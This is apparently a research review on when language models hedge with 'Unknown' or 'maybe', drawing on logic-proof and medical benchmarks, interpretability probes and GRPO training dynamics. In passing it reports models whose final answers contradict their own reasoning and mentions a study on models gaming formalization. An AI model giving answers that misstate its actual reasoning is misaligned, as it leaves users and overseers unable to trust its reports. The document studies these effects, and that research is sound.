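In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate logic problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They told the models to answer "True" if they proved the statement, "False" if they proved its negation and "Uncertain" otherwise. On 100 problems where "Uncertain" is never correct, both models gave that answer about 27% of the time. When they answered "True" or "False", GPT-5 was right 98.2% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 96.7%.

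In an example from Ling and colleagues, GPT-5.4-nano had to decide whether "Kendra is presidential", which follows if "that greenbottle is a thirstiness". Without "Unknown" as an option, the model derived the claim about the greenbottle from other facts and answered "True". With the option, it noted that no fact states the claim, didn't try to derive it and answered "Unknown". Ling and colleagues conclude that the model cut the proof short because "Unknown" was available. They may be right, but a model can also miss a proof on one attempt and find it on another with the same prompt.

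Juran and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the open model gpt-oss-120b 763 problems from FLD×2 in which the facts either prove or disprove the statement. The models could also answer "neutral", their equivalent of "unknown". Almost every error was a "neutral" answer, meaning that the model had failed to find a derivation. DeepSeek got 90.5% of its readable answers right, so it hedged on less than 10% of them, compared with 42.4% on FLD in the experiment by Ling and colleagues. Both experiments offered a hedging option, so the gap suggests that the option alone does not produce a high rate of hedging, although the prompts, the selection of problems and probably the amount of reasoning differed.

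Some of the hedges in FLD×2 come from its strange English. The puzzles often express a general rule with "some" or "something", as in "Some man is unplanned if the one is a kind of a shadowed". The models sometimes took such a sentence to be about one particular man, which is a reasonable reading. When Juran and colleagues changed only that word in 161 problems, for instance from "something" to "everything", accuracy rose by 7 points for gpt-oss-120b and 5 for DeepSeek, though both gains were close to the smallest the experiment could detect.

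They also built new, clearly worded problems whose proofs can't skip any planned step. On these, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 89% for proofs of one to three steps to 10% for proofs of 13 or more. It again failed by answering "neutral", and in every error the researchers traced by hand, the premise it reported as missing was in the text. DeepSeek, a more capable model given the same options, solved all the problems at every length.

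When models fail to find a proof, they can show a similar pattern even if "unknown" isn't an option. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim gave eight models sets of facts and rules and asked whether a given statement was provable. The models could answer only yes or no, and half the statements were provable. Once proofs were more than ten levels deep, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 increasingly answered no. GPT-5.5 had a milder bias toward no.

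At a depth of 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements, claiming that some condition lacked support when it was in fact supported. It also correctly rejected 91 unprovable ones, but only 11% of those traces identified the missing fact. These problems are far longer than FLD's, with about 62,000 tokens of input at that depth. Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models are effectively giving up. But "no" is a definite answer here, so a tendency to avoid definite answers can't explain the bias toward rejection.

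Some hedges on FOLIO may be correct. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked one part of the collection by hand, corrected 8.4% of the answers and judged 17.8% of the sentences ambiguous. That part is too small to have supplied all 500 questions that Ling and colleagues used, but the rest of FOLIO may have similar problems. The models hedged on only 15% to 22% of FOLIO questions, so a few percent of wrong answers in the collection would account for a noticeable share of the hedges.

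Ling and colleagues also gave the models questions whose correct answer was "Unknown". The models chose "Unknown" for 85.1% of these questions, compared with 34.5% of answerable ones. Failed proofs would produce this gap, because a search for a proof should nearly always fail when no proof exists but only sometimes when one does. A moderate preference for "Unknown" would also produce it in a model that also reasons about the facts. The gap therefore rules out only the view that models choose "Unknown" regardless of the question.

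Some evidence suggests that a model's willingness to commit to an answer can vary separately from its skill. Juran and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to give labels without written reasoning. After training only on problems with long proofs, it answered "neutral" to half of the provable or disprovable FLD×2 problems. When it did commit, it was as accurate as versions trained on other mixtures of problems. Including short proofs in the training prevented the excess hedging. Ling and colleagues propose a similar explanation for their three models, that instruction tuning teaches them to choose "Unknown" over an answer they already have. That could account for the 15% to 32% of hedged questions that the models could apparently answer.

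The two explanations can also work together. When the only options are "True" and "False", a model that hasn't found a proof has a reason to keep looking, because one of them must be right. When "Unknown" is also an option, the model can stop at the first apparent gap and still give an answer that seems justified. The extra option would then cause the hedge by shortening the search, and the model would appear to withhold an answer it never reached.

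## When is "maybe" the right answer, and do models keep it for those cases?

"Maybe" can be the right answer because the evidence is mixed, or because a mistake would do more harm than not answering. Models don't reliably keep it for those cases. On medical questions, they often give a definite answer where experts consider the evidence too weak, and they also hedge where experts consider it sufficient. The relative frequency of the two errors depends heavily on the test.

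### When a hedge pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts *c* points for a wrong one and gives *a* points for a hedge. If a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving that answer earns on average

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 + *c*) − *c*.

Hedging pays when this is less than *a*, which means when

*p* < (*a* + *c*) ÷ (1 + *c*).

If a hedge earns nothing (*a* = 0), the threshold depends only on the cost of a mistake:

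| Cost of a wrong answer (*c*) | Hedge if confidence is below | Average score for answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% (never hedge) | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |

Most benchmarks use the first row and report plain accuracy. "I don't know", or a hedge made only out of doubt, scores the same as a mistake, so even a blind guess does better on average. Training on such scores favors guessing.

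On a true-or-false question, one answer always has a probability of at least 50%, so hedging can't score better than picking the likelier answer unless a mistake loses more points than a right answer earns. When Ling and colleagues made models choose between "True" and "False" on questions they had hedged on, the models got about 66% right. Those answers would have earned an average of 0.32 points each with a penalty of *c* = 1 for wrong answers, but lost 0.36 with *c* = 3. Hedging would therefore have been sensible under the harsher scoring, even though the hedges were false as statements about the puzzles.

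The rule changes if "maybe" is one of the labels that can be correct. A "maybe" then earns 1 point or loses *c*, like any other answer, so the penalty for a mistake no longer affects the choice and the model should give the most probable label. If it puts "yes" at 45%, "no" at 40% and "maybe" at 15%, "yes" is still its best answer, even though it is very unsure. It should answer "maybe" only if it thinks that label is more likely to be correct than either "yes" or "no".

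### What "maybe" means in PubMedQA

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) is a test built from medical articles whose titles are questions, such as whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) afterwards. The model reads each article's abstract without its conclusion and answers "yes", "no" or "maybe".

Two medical trainees labelled 1,000 of these questions. One also read the conclusion, while the other read only the text given to the models. They discussed any question they disagreed on and dropped it if they still couldn't agree. The final labels were 55.2% "yes", 33.8% "no" and 11.0% "maybe". A program that always answers "yes" therefore gets 55.2% right, and a model that never answers "maybe" can still get 89%.

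On the half of the questions set aside for testing, the initial label from the trainee who read the conclusion matched the final label 90.4% of the time, and the other trainee's matched 78.0% of the time. Jin and colleagues report these figures as human performance, but both are probably a little high because the trainees helped set the labels they were scored against.

The "maybe" labels are open to dispute because they rest on a convention. Jin and colleagues concede that, strictly speaking, most of the questions could be answered "maybe", since hardly any treatment helps everyone. To avoid a trivial test, they chose "yes" when the groups differed significantly and "no" when they didn't. They kept "maybe" for papers where the answer is yes under some conditions and no under others, or where only some of the treatments asked about work.

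So weak evidence doesn't make the label "maybe" in PubMedQA. If a small trial finds no significant difference, the label is "no", even though the trial may have been too small to detect a real benefit. In the statin study, 16% of patients on statins developed atrial fibrillation, compared with 33% of the others. The study apparently looked back at one hospital's patients and did not assign statins at random, and its authors concluded only that the treatment "seems to reduce" the condition. The label is "yes", though a cautious doctor could reasonably answer "maybe".

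A model can't follow this convention reliably if nobody explains it. The prompt in Inspect Evals' *PubMedQA*, a version of the test in a UK government collection, lists the three options without defining them and requires a single-letter reply. The sample question is whether fainting in the bath is a childhood form of an allergic-type reaction to water, and the evidence is a report on eight infants. The prompt doesn't specify whether eight cases are enough for a "yes". Claude 3.5 Haiku got 74.8% right on this version, close to the score of the trainee who had the same information.

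Models seem to do much worse without the abstracts. Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025), in *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, gave 16 models a Swedish translation of the questions. The questions average eight words, so the models apparently had to answer from memory. Only two, both versions of Llama, beat the 55.2% they would have scored by always answering "yes". GPT-4 Turbo scored 53.9%, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 40.6% and GPT-4o scored 27.9%.

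Moëll and colleagues report that many models leaned towards "yes" or "maybe". In their confusion matrices, which are tables of the answers given for each correct label, o3's answers were more scattered than GPT-4 Turbo's. Newer models generally had a weaker preference for "yes", which lowered their scores because "yes" is the most common label.

GPT-4o's score of 27.9% suggests that it hedged a lot. Always answering "no" would have scored 33.8%, so mixing up "yes" and "no" is very unlikely to explain the lower score. GPT-4o must have either answered "maybe" often or given many answers in a format that the scoring program rejected, a problem that also occurred in this test. If it was mostly hedging, "maybe" was an honest response to questions that came without evidence, but it was the correct label only 11% of the time.

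### Models and systematic reviews

Systematic reviews provide a better standard for judging when the evidence is too weak. Reviewers gather the studies on a question, pool the results where possible and rate the quality of the evidence. Cochrane, a nonprofit network of medical researchers, publishes some of the most respected reviews.

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models by giving them the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews. The test, MedEvidence, has 284 questions about whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same when one treatment is compared with another. Two of the five possible answers are hedges. "Insufficient data" means no study provided enough data to analyze the question, and "uncertain effect" means the reviewers analyzed the data but could not reach a definite conclusion.

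The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions. Three clinicians, who spent about ten minutes on each question, averaged 72% on samples of 20. The models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", where every model did poorly. The confusion matrices show that the models tended to avoid "uncertain effect" and often chose a more definite answer, particularly "no difference".

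For example, one question concerned a trial in which some schools tested pupils daily after contact with a COVID case and others sent them home for ten days. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because many test results were missing and the estimate was imprecise. No model got this question right. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" based on the similar infection rates in the two groups.

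Polzak and colleagues attribute such errors to a lack of scientific skepticism, and the examples support this because the models tend to accept a study's result without assessing how reliable it is. Instructions to grade each study's design and quality didn't solve the problem. Accuracy also didn't change much when the researchers removed the request to reason step by step, so the written reasoning probably isn't the main cause.

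The models sometimes made the opposite error. In three of the published examples, a DeepSeek model wrongly answered "uncertain effect" because the studies seemed to disagree. One question was whether closing a hole in the heart prevents strokes better than medication. Two trials found no significant benefit, and a third found one only in its secondary analyses. The reviewers concluded "no difference", as did 16 of 24 models, but DeepSeek V3 treated the third trial as conflicting with the others and left the question open. All the models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge evidence better.

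### Hedging too much and too little on one test

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, show that a model can make both errors on the same test. They had GPT-4o turn the abstracts of Cochrane reviews and passages from clinical guidelines into questions with the answers "yes", "no" or "no evidence". The models then answered the review questions, and apparently the guideline questions too, without seeing the source text. The counts in the last two columns follow from the published error rates:

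| Questions | Model | Correct label is "no evidence" | Model answered "no evidence" | Of those, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,530 from reviews | GPT-5 | 1,054 | about 1,300 | about 390 |
| 8,530 from reviews | GPT-4o-mini | 1,054 | about 950 | about 180 |
| 10,456 from guidelines | GPT-4o-mini | 316 | about 3,870 | about 190 |

GPT-5 used "no evidence" about 23% more often than it should have, but it missed 63% of the questions where that label was correct because it used the label mostly on the wrong questions. GPT-4o-mini used the label slightly too rarely on the review questions and about twelve times too often on the guideline questions. A model's overall rate of hedging is therefore a poor measure of whether it hedges on the right questions.

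Flawed questions partly explain the guideline result. GPT-4o wrote each question from a passage of about 2,000 characters, often taken from an insurance company's policy document, and some make little sense without the passage. One listed question is whether "an intervention" is acceptable because it does minimal harm, but it doesn't name the intervention. GPT-4o-mini sensibly answered "no evidence", but the correct label was "yes".

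Wang and Chen give a clearer example of hedging too little. GPT-5 was asked whether surgery to fix the shoulder blade in place improves arm function in people with muscular dystrophy. It wrote that there were no randomized trials and that all the data were observational, but it still answered "yes" when the correct label was "no evidence". This resembles hedged reasoning followed by a definite label, although observational data can be a coherent basis for a "yes". In the explanations that Wang and Chen inspected, phrases like "limited evidence" and "mixed results" were also more common when GPT-5's answer was wrong than when it was right, so the doubt in the text was a useful warning that was missing from the label.

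The distinction between "no" and "no evidence" is also unclear. When a trial found no significant difference between two ways of fixing a shoulder implant, GPT-5 answered "no", and Wang and Chen counted this as an error because the label was "no evidence". A comparison of fluoxetine with placebo in seasonal depression also found no significant difference, but its label was "no". In PubMedQA, both would be "no". Human reviewers agreed with about 85% of a sample of GPT-4o's questions and answers, and much of the disagreement came from one reviewer who distinguished "no" from "no evidence" differently.

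Some of the hedges occur on questions where experts also have doubts. Wang and Chen also asked about roughly 2,580 recommendations from the American Heart Association, for which the correct label was apparently always "yes". GPT-4o-mini made 158 errors, of which 132 were hedges, and 115 of the errors concerned recommendations that the association classed as weak. One recommendation labeled "yes" is for a brain hemorrhage treatment whose effectiveness the guideline calls "not well established". GPT-4o-mini answered "no", but a hedge would have been more accurate than the official "yes".

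Much of the misuse of "maybe" seems to come from missing information. When Wang and Chen gave GPT-5 the abstract of the review behind each question, its accuracy rose from 67.8% to an estimated 93.2%. Without the abstracts, it had either wrongly answered "no evidence" or failed to give that answer when it was correct on about 18% of the questions, so most of these errors must have disappeared. But the abstracts included the reviewers' conclusions, which made the task much easier than judging the evidence from the original studies.

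### When every definite option is wrong

The strongest evidence that models hedge too little comes from multiple-choice tests with the correct answer removed. In MedQAbstain, the test used in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, models rarely chose "I abstain" even when the question was hidden, although the researchers had described abstaining as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences.

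Suppose three options remain and nothing in their wording hints at the answer. A model that can't see the question should be at most about 33% confident in any of them. Under the hedging rule, it should abstain if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than half the reward for a right one, and in medicine the harm from a mistake is usually far greater than that. But exam options nearly always include the right answer, and no penalty for mistakes is stated, so a model that treats the task as an ordinary exam will guess.

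*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) similarly tested 17 models, replacing the correct answer with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". On difficult real cases from a medical journal, with three wrong diagnoses as the other options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about 50% of the time when that was the replacement, compared with 25% for "I don't know" and 20% for "I need assistance". Otherwise, it picked a wrong diagnosis.

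The three phrases don't mean the same thing, so the drop from 50% to 25% isn't purely a loss of caution. When a model has correctly ruled out every diagnosis, "None of the above" is true, while "I don't know" describes its conclusion poorly. Still, either answer is better than a wrong diagnosis, which GPT-5.2 chose in 75% of the cases where the alternative was "I don't know".

Guo and colleagues use "humility deficit" for the gap between how often a model finds the right answer when one is present and how often it abstains when none is. They found that this gap generally grows with model size. It can also widen when accuracy improves faster than abstention, so larger models are not necessarily less cautious. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the models slightly more cautious, raising the rate of abstention by 2 to 9 percentage points depending on the test.

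### Which tasks produce which error

Models answered "Unknown" to a third of Ling and colleagues' solvable logic questions, but they rarely abstained on medical questions with no correct option. One untested explanation for both results is that models give the answer that best fits their incomplete work. When a model fails to find a proof, that answer is "Unknown". In a multiple-choice medical question, it is usually a diagnosis that looks more plausible than the rest, even if the model can't confirm it. Models would then hedge too much on logic puzzles and too little on medical questions without any general tendency toward caution or confidence.

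The number of options also affects how often models abstain. Guo and colleagues kept the questions the same and raised the number of wrong diagnoses from one to three. On the journal cases, the abstention rate fell nearly twice as fast as accuracy on questions that included the right answer, and for GPT-5.2 it fell three to four times as fast. Each extra diagnosis is another one the model might mistake for the right answer. This is better evidence than Ling and colleagues' comparison of true-or-false and four-option tests, because those tests also differed in other ways.

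The wording of the third option had a large effect in the medical test but almost none in the logic test, probably because the logic prompt had already explained the option. In the medical test, the wording was the only explanation of what choosing it meant.

Giving models the option to abstain has mixed effects. It helped in *Knowing When to Abstain*, where larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little. But Guo and colleagues found that adding "I don't know" to the options can increase the number of wrong choices.

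There is less evidence on stakes. MedQAbstain's warning about clinical consequences evidently wasn't enough to make models abstain, but the warning didn't give a value for *c*. A radiology test described in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* includes confidence in its scoring. Models and radiologists rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, scored 758. The score reflects both skill and caution, so the gap could come from misread scans, misplaced confidence or both.

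## When a model hedges, had its reasoning reached a definite conclusion?

When a model hedges, its reasoning has probably sometimes reached a definite conclusion, but nobody has shown how often. In the main experiment on this question, a small language model found a definite conclusion in 78% of the reasoning traces that ended in "Unknown". It probably overcounted, and the conclusions it found were wrong almost as often as they were right. Research on models' internal layers suggests that a late layer can displace a correct answer, but it doesn't suggest that this happens when a model hedges.

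### Reading the traces

Ling and colleagues tested whether offering "Unknown" as an option changes a model's reasoning or only its final answer. They took the traces from their true-or-false experiment, written with and without that option, and used DeBERTa, a small language model, to classify whether each trace implied the statement in question, contradicted it or did neither. They counted the trace's conclusion as "True", "False" or "Unknown" respectively.

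Across all the questions, the option made little difference to the traces. DeBERTa failed to find the correct answer in 34.4% of the traces without the option and 37.0% with it, but the models' accuracy fell from 79.4% to 59.5%. The researchers conclude that the reasoning remains largely intact and that the model's later layers override its answer.

These averages hide a bigger change, because the models hedged on only about a third of the questions. The table covers just those questions, and two of the figures in the middle column follow from the published counts:

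| DeBERTa's reading of the trace | Without "Unknown" | With "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the correct answer | 50.3% | 40.6% |
| Supports the opposite answer | about 36% | 37.4% |
| Supports neither | about 14% | 22.1% |

So the option did affect the reasoning on the questions that matter here. Still, more than three quarters of the hedged traces apparently supported "True" or "False", which, taken at face value, means that most of the hedges were only in the label.

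Of the 805 hedged traces with a definite reading, 52.0% supported the correct answer. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26). The traces are therefore much better evidence that the models' reasoning reached a definite answer before they hedged than that it reached the correct one. Ling and colleagues accept that the traces alone don't show that a correct answer survived, and they rely instead on their reruns, which led to the 32% estimate discussed earlier.

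### Did DeBERTa read the traces correctly?

DeBERTa evidently misclassified many traces. When "Unknown" was not an option, the models answered 79.4% of the questions correctly, but DeBERTa found the correct conclusion in only 65.6% of the traces. If the traces agreed with the answers, DeBERTa misclassified at least 13.8% of them.

Classifiers of this kind tend to choose "neither" too often, which would hide some definite conclusions. But the way the researchers handled long traces has the opposite effect. DeBERTa can read only 512 tokens at a time, so they split longer traces into overlapping passages and used the passage with the strongest evidence for or against the statement. One suggestive passage is therefore enough for the whole trace to be labeled as reaching a definite conclusion, even if the reasoning model later rejects the idea. A failed search for a proof is likely to contain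 such passages.

Ling and colleagues point out that this inflates right and wrong readings equally, so the two can still be compared fairly. But the 78% could still be inflated. If many hedged traces reach no conclusion and DeBERTa picks a side more or less arbitrarily, about half of its picks will be correct, which is what happened.

Neither of the two hedged traces printed in the paper reaches a conclusion. One is the trace about Kendra described earlier, where the answer "Unknown" is wrong but matches the reasoning.

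The other trace concerns whether "Jack is a thing and an iPhone". The premises imply that Jack is human, and one of them is "Jack is either a human or a phone". GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that Jack could be human without being a phone, concluded that the premises don't entail the statement, and answered "Uncertain". DeBERTa classified the trace as supporting "False", the official answer. The researchers agreed with that classification because the trace describes a situation in which the statement is false.

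One such situation isn't enough to make the answer "False", which requires the statement to fail in every situation the premises allow. The model argued only that the premises leave the matter open, so its reasoning and its label agree. The official answer is itself debatable, because it depends on reading "either … or" as "but not both". If Jack could be both a human and a phone, "Uncertain" is correct.

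In some traces, models hedge even more openly. One model, given "Cerulean" in place of "Unknown", wrote that it couldn't determine the truth value from the premises and added, "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty." The answer follows from the reasoning, even though the label looks absurd.

Ling and colleagues checked 300 samples by hand but don't report how often they agreed with DeBERTa. A more capable judge that can report "no conclusion" would give a better estimate. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), a study of models whose answers change under pressure, used a language model to extract the chosen option from each trace. GPT-4o then reread 100 traces in which, according to this first judge, the model had reached the correct answer but given a different one. It found the same option in 86, no commitment in 13 and a different option in one. Both judges could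 have made the same mistakes, but their readings are much better supported than DeBERTa's. No one appears to have used such a method on a large set of hedged answers.

### Hedging with no written reasoning

Models also hedge when they write no reasoning. In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave 204 FOLIO problems, written as logical formulas, to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked for only a label. They instructed the models to use "Unknown" only if the premises left both "True" and "False" possible. GPT-5.2 still hedged on 41.5% of the questions whose answer was "True" or "False", and Claude on 72.6%. The models that reasoned step by step in Ling and colleagues' study hedged far less on FOLIO, but they were different models and read the problems in ordinary English.

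Huang and colleagues then tested whether the models had reached definite answers before hedging. They asked about the negation of each statement and told the models to reconsider any "Unknown". If a model still answered "Unknown" to both the statement and its negation, they asked it whether the premises entailed the statement, yes or no, and then whether they entailed its negation. A model that already had an answer should have given it during these steps. But the share of wrong hedges fell only to 36.3% for GPT-5.2 and 53.3% for Claude. Most of these hedges apparently came from models that hadn't solved the problem, which is unsurprising when they had no room to work out a proof.

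### The provisional answer at each layer

Researchers can also look for an overridden answer inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer:

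scores at layer ℓ = *W* × *h*(ℓ),

where *h*(ℓ) is the list of numbers after layer ℓ, usually rescaled first, and *W* is the matrix the model normally uses only at the end. The result is a provisional next word, the one the model would choose if it had to stop at that layer.

Ling and colleagues applied the lens to three versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B. One was the base model, one had also gone through instruction tuning, and one had gone from the base model straight to reinforcement learning. They asked each version FLD logic questions in two ways, with the answers "PROVED" and "DISPROVED" or with "UNKNOWN" as a third choice. At each of 33 layers, they calculated

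log P(UNKNOWN) − log[P(PROVED) + P(DISPROVED)],

which measures how strongly the model favors "UNKNOWN" over the other two answers combined. They then compared the scores with and without the third choice.

When "UNKNOWN" was offered as an answer, its score rose sharply only in the last eight layers. By the final layer, it had risen by 11.7 in the instruction-tuned version, 5.4 in the base model and 0.6 in the version trained by reinforcement learning alone. The researchers take this as evidence of a late override that comes mainly from instruction tuning.

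We would expect a large rise anyway. The two-choice prompt doesn't include "UNKNOWN", so a model that follows instructions well should give the word almost no probability. The three-choice prompt includes it, with instructions for when to use it. If the score uses natural logarithms, a rise of 11.7 multiplies the odds of "UNKNOWN" by about 120,000. Hypothetical starting odds of one to a million would become about one to eight, and the model would still usually answer "PROVED" or "DISPROVED".

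The rise also seems to have little to do with whether the model hedges on a question. The researchers compared 95 questions that had led to hedges with 111 that had led to wrong answers even without the third choice. The two groups' final "UNKNOWN" scores differed by only 1.0 in the instruction-tuned version and by 0.5 or less in the other versions.

The experiment does not establish the override explanation, for two reasons. The prompts demanded a one-word answer, so there was no written reasoning for the later layers to override. The score also adds "PROVED" and "DISPROVED" together, so it can't show whether the middle layers favored the correct one. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred that the middle layers did so from the low "UNKNOWN" score in those layers and from the models' success when forced to choose.

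That low score is weak evidence, because the lens works poorly in the middle of a model. It assumes that the numbers there already have the format the final step uses, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of such methods, warns that they may be organized very differently. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) used the lens on two-option questions and found that the top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word rather than an answer letter. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that information a model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked word. A model's computation could therefore already favor "UNKNOWN" long before the lens detects it.

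### Correct hedges also appear late

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the late rise also occurs when a model is right to hedge, so it is not a reliable sign of an override. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. For each question, they compared the score of the most likely token to begin an answer with that of the most likely token to begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". They then traced how much each part of the model contributed to the difference.

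Even when the models correctly abstained, the contributions favored answering through the first 80% of the layers, then shifted sharply towards abstention. In Olmo, the rise began about three quarters of the way through the layers. Late shifts are also normal for predictions in general. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to settle in slightly later layers than right ones, but the correlation was mostly weak.

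Another result from Nguyen and colleagues gives some support to the idea that models lose information before the output. On average, the final scores favored abstaining on 32.0% of answerable questions. A small classifier trained on the contributions of the models' most important parts wrongly abstained on only 12.7%. The models therefore contained better information about which questions were answerable than their final scores reflected. But this doesn't show that the models had reached the answers, and the classifier had the advantage of training on labelled examples.

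### Reading the answer from earlier layers

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked for the correct answer in earlier layers, though on a much simpler task. They asked small open models how many times a letter appears in a word. The models did little better than chance, and Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1". Yet a simple classifier trained on the models' internal numbers recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers, including when the model's own answer was wrong.

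The researchers then applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers and found that the last layers widened the gap between the wrong count and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer's two main components widened it by about 9 and 8 percentage points. This result is the closest published match to the override that Ling and colleagues propose.

The experiment still isn't conclusive. A classifier can extract information that the model never uses, and this one did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Some information about the count was apparently lost before the last layers could suppress it. Choosing only wrong answers also guarantees that the wrong count ends up ahead, and the gap will usually widen as a model becomes more certain. The task also had no "Unknown" option, so the experiment shows how a late override could work, but not that it causes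 hedges.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, studied abstention more directly by making models answer before they could hedge. Each model first answered a question without being told that it could later withdraw the answer. It was then shown its answer, along with its trace if it was a reasoning model, and either committed to the answer or replaced it with "I don't know". Four reasoning models withdrew 4% to 46% of their answers, depending on the model and the test. Their withdrawal rate was 5 to 26 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. Models will therefore abandon a definite conclusion, at least when a second prompt gives them the option.

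Kumaran also examined Gemma 4 31B's internal numbers just after the model had answered and before it saw the second prompt. From these, a simple classifier could predict whether the model would withdraw its answer. Given one answer the model later withdrew and one it kept, the classifier ranked them correctly 94% of the time. A similar classifier for telling right answers from wrong ones scored only 66%. The two classifiers relied on almost unrelated patterns, so Gemma's tendency to keep an answer was largely separate from whether the answer was right. A model could therefore plausibly withhold a correct answer. The signal that predicted withdrawal built up through the middle layers, which makes a purely last-minute override less likely.

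In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) gave Qwen3-4B pairs of similar questions, such as who wrote a real novel and who wrote an invented one, and calculated the average difference between its internal responses. Adding this difference to a middle layer made the model abstain more often, and subtracting it made the model abstain less often. Random changes had no such effect. The pattern was nearly the same with the model's thinking mode on or off. With thinking on, however, the change could have affected the reasoning as well as the reply, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra hedges began in the reasoning or only in the reply.

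## How can training separate the answer from the reasoning?

Two common kinds of training could make a model's answer less consistent with its reasoning. Reinforcement learning often rewards a right answer regardless of the reasoning before it, and instruction tuning may teach models to answer "unknown" too readily. The measured effects are fairly small so far. In the best before-and-after comparison, reinforcement learning lowered consistency by about three to four percentage points. Instruction tuning increased hedging in small models but hardly at all in larger ones.

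### How GRPO assigns credit

In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, a program scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, for example 1 point for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, samples several responses to the same question and compares them. Each response gets an advantage:

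advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If the responses in a group are all correct or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that group.

Suppose a model writes four responses to the fertilizer puzzle, whose answer is "True", and two of them get the label right. The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1 and −1:

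| Response | Reasoning | Label | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sound | True | 1 | +1 |
| B | Faulty | True | 1 | +1 |
| C | Sound | Uncertain | 0 | −1 |
| D | Faulty | False | 0 | −1 |

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) explain in *GRPO-CARE* that every token in a response gets that response's advantage. Training therefore discourages all of response C, including its correct case analysis, because of one wrong word at the end, and encourages all of response B, including its bad argument.

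In this group, sound reasoning appears once with +1 and once with −1, and so does faulty reasoning. The credit for reasoning therefore cancels out, and training consistently reinforces only the answer "True".

If the reward required sound reasoning as well as the right label, only response A would earn the point. Its advantage would rise to +1.73, and the other three would each get −0.58. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) points out that one wrongly rewarded response distorts the credit of the whole group in this way, because GRPO scores each response against the others.

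Lucky answers are also rewarded most on hard questions. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) gives figures for groups of five, using a slightly different formula for the standard deviation. A right answer gets +1.79 if it is the only one in its group, but +0.45 if four of the five are right. A right answer is also most likely to be luck on questions the model usually gets wrong.

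*Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) estimates how often training assigns credit wrongly. The experiment sampled four answers after each piece of reasoning and calculated separate advantages for the reasoning and the answers. The two had opposite signs in 25.65% of cases on a trajectory-prediction task and 24.83% on an object-detection task. Ordinary GRPO samples only one answer per piece of reasoning, so it would have pushed the reasoning in the wrong direction in roughly a quarter of cases. Reasoning that is good on average can still lead to a poor answer, so these figures don't measure how often answers contradict their reasoning.

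### Consistency before and after reinforcement learning

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest before-and-after comparison in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and video, in a version that had already learned from written examples of reasoning. They then trained it with GRPO on 9,200 questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether its answers agreed with its reasoning.

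Two other teams measured consistency only after GRPO. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose the next step in first-person videos of everyday tasks. In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the same model to judge whether a computer agent's next action, such as a click, was correct. The trained model's reasoning sometimes supported an action that its final answer marked as incorrect.

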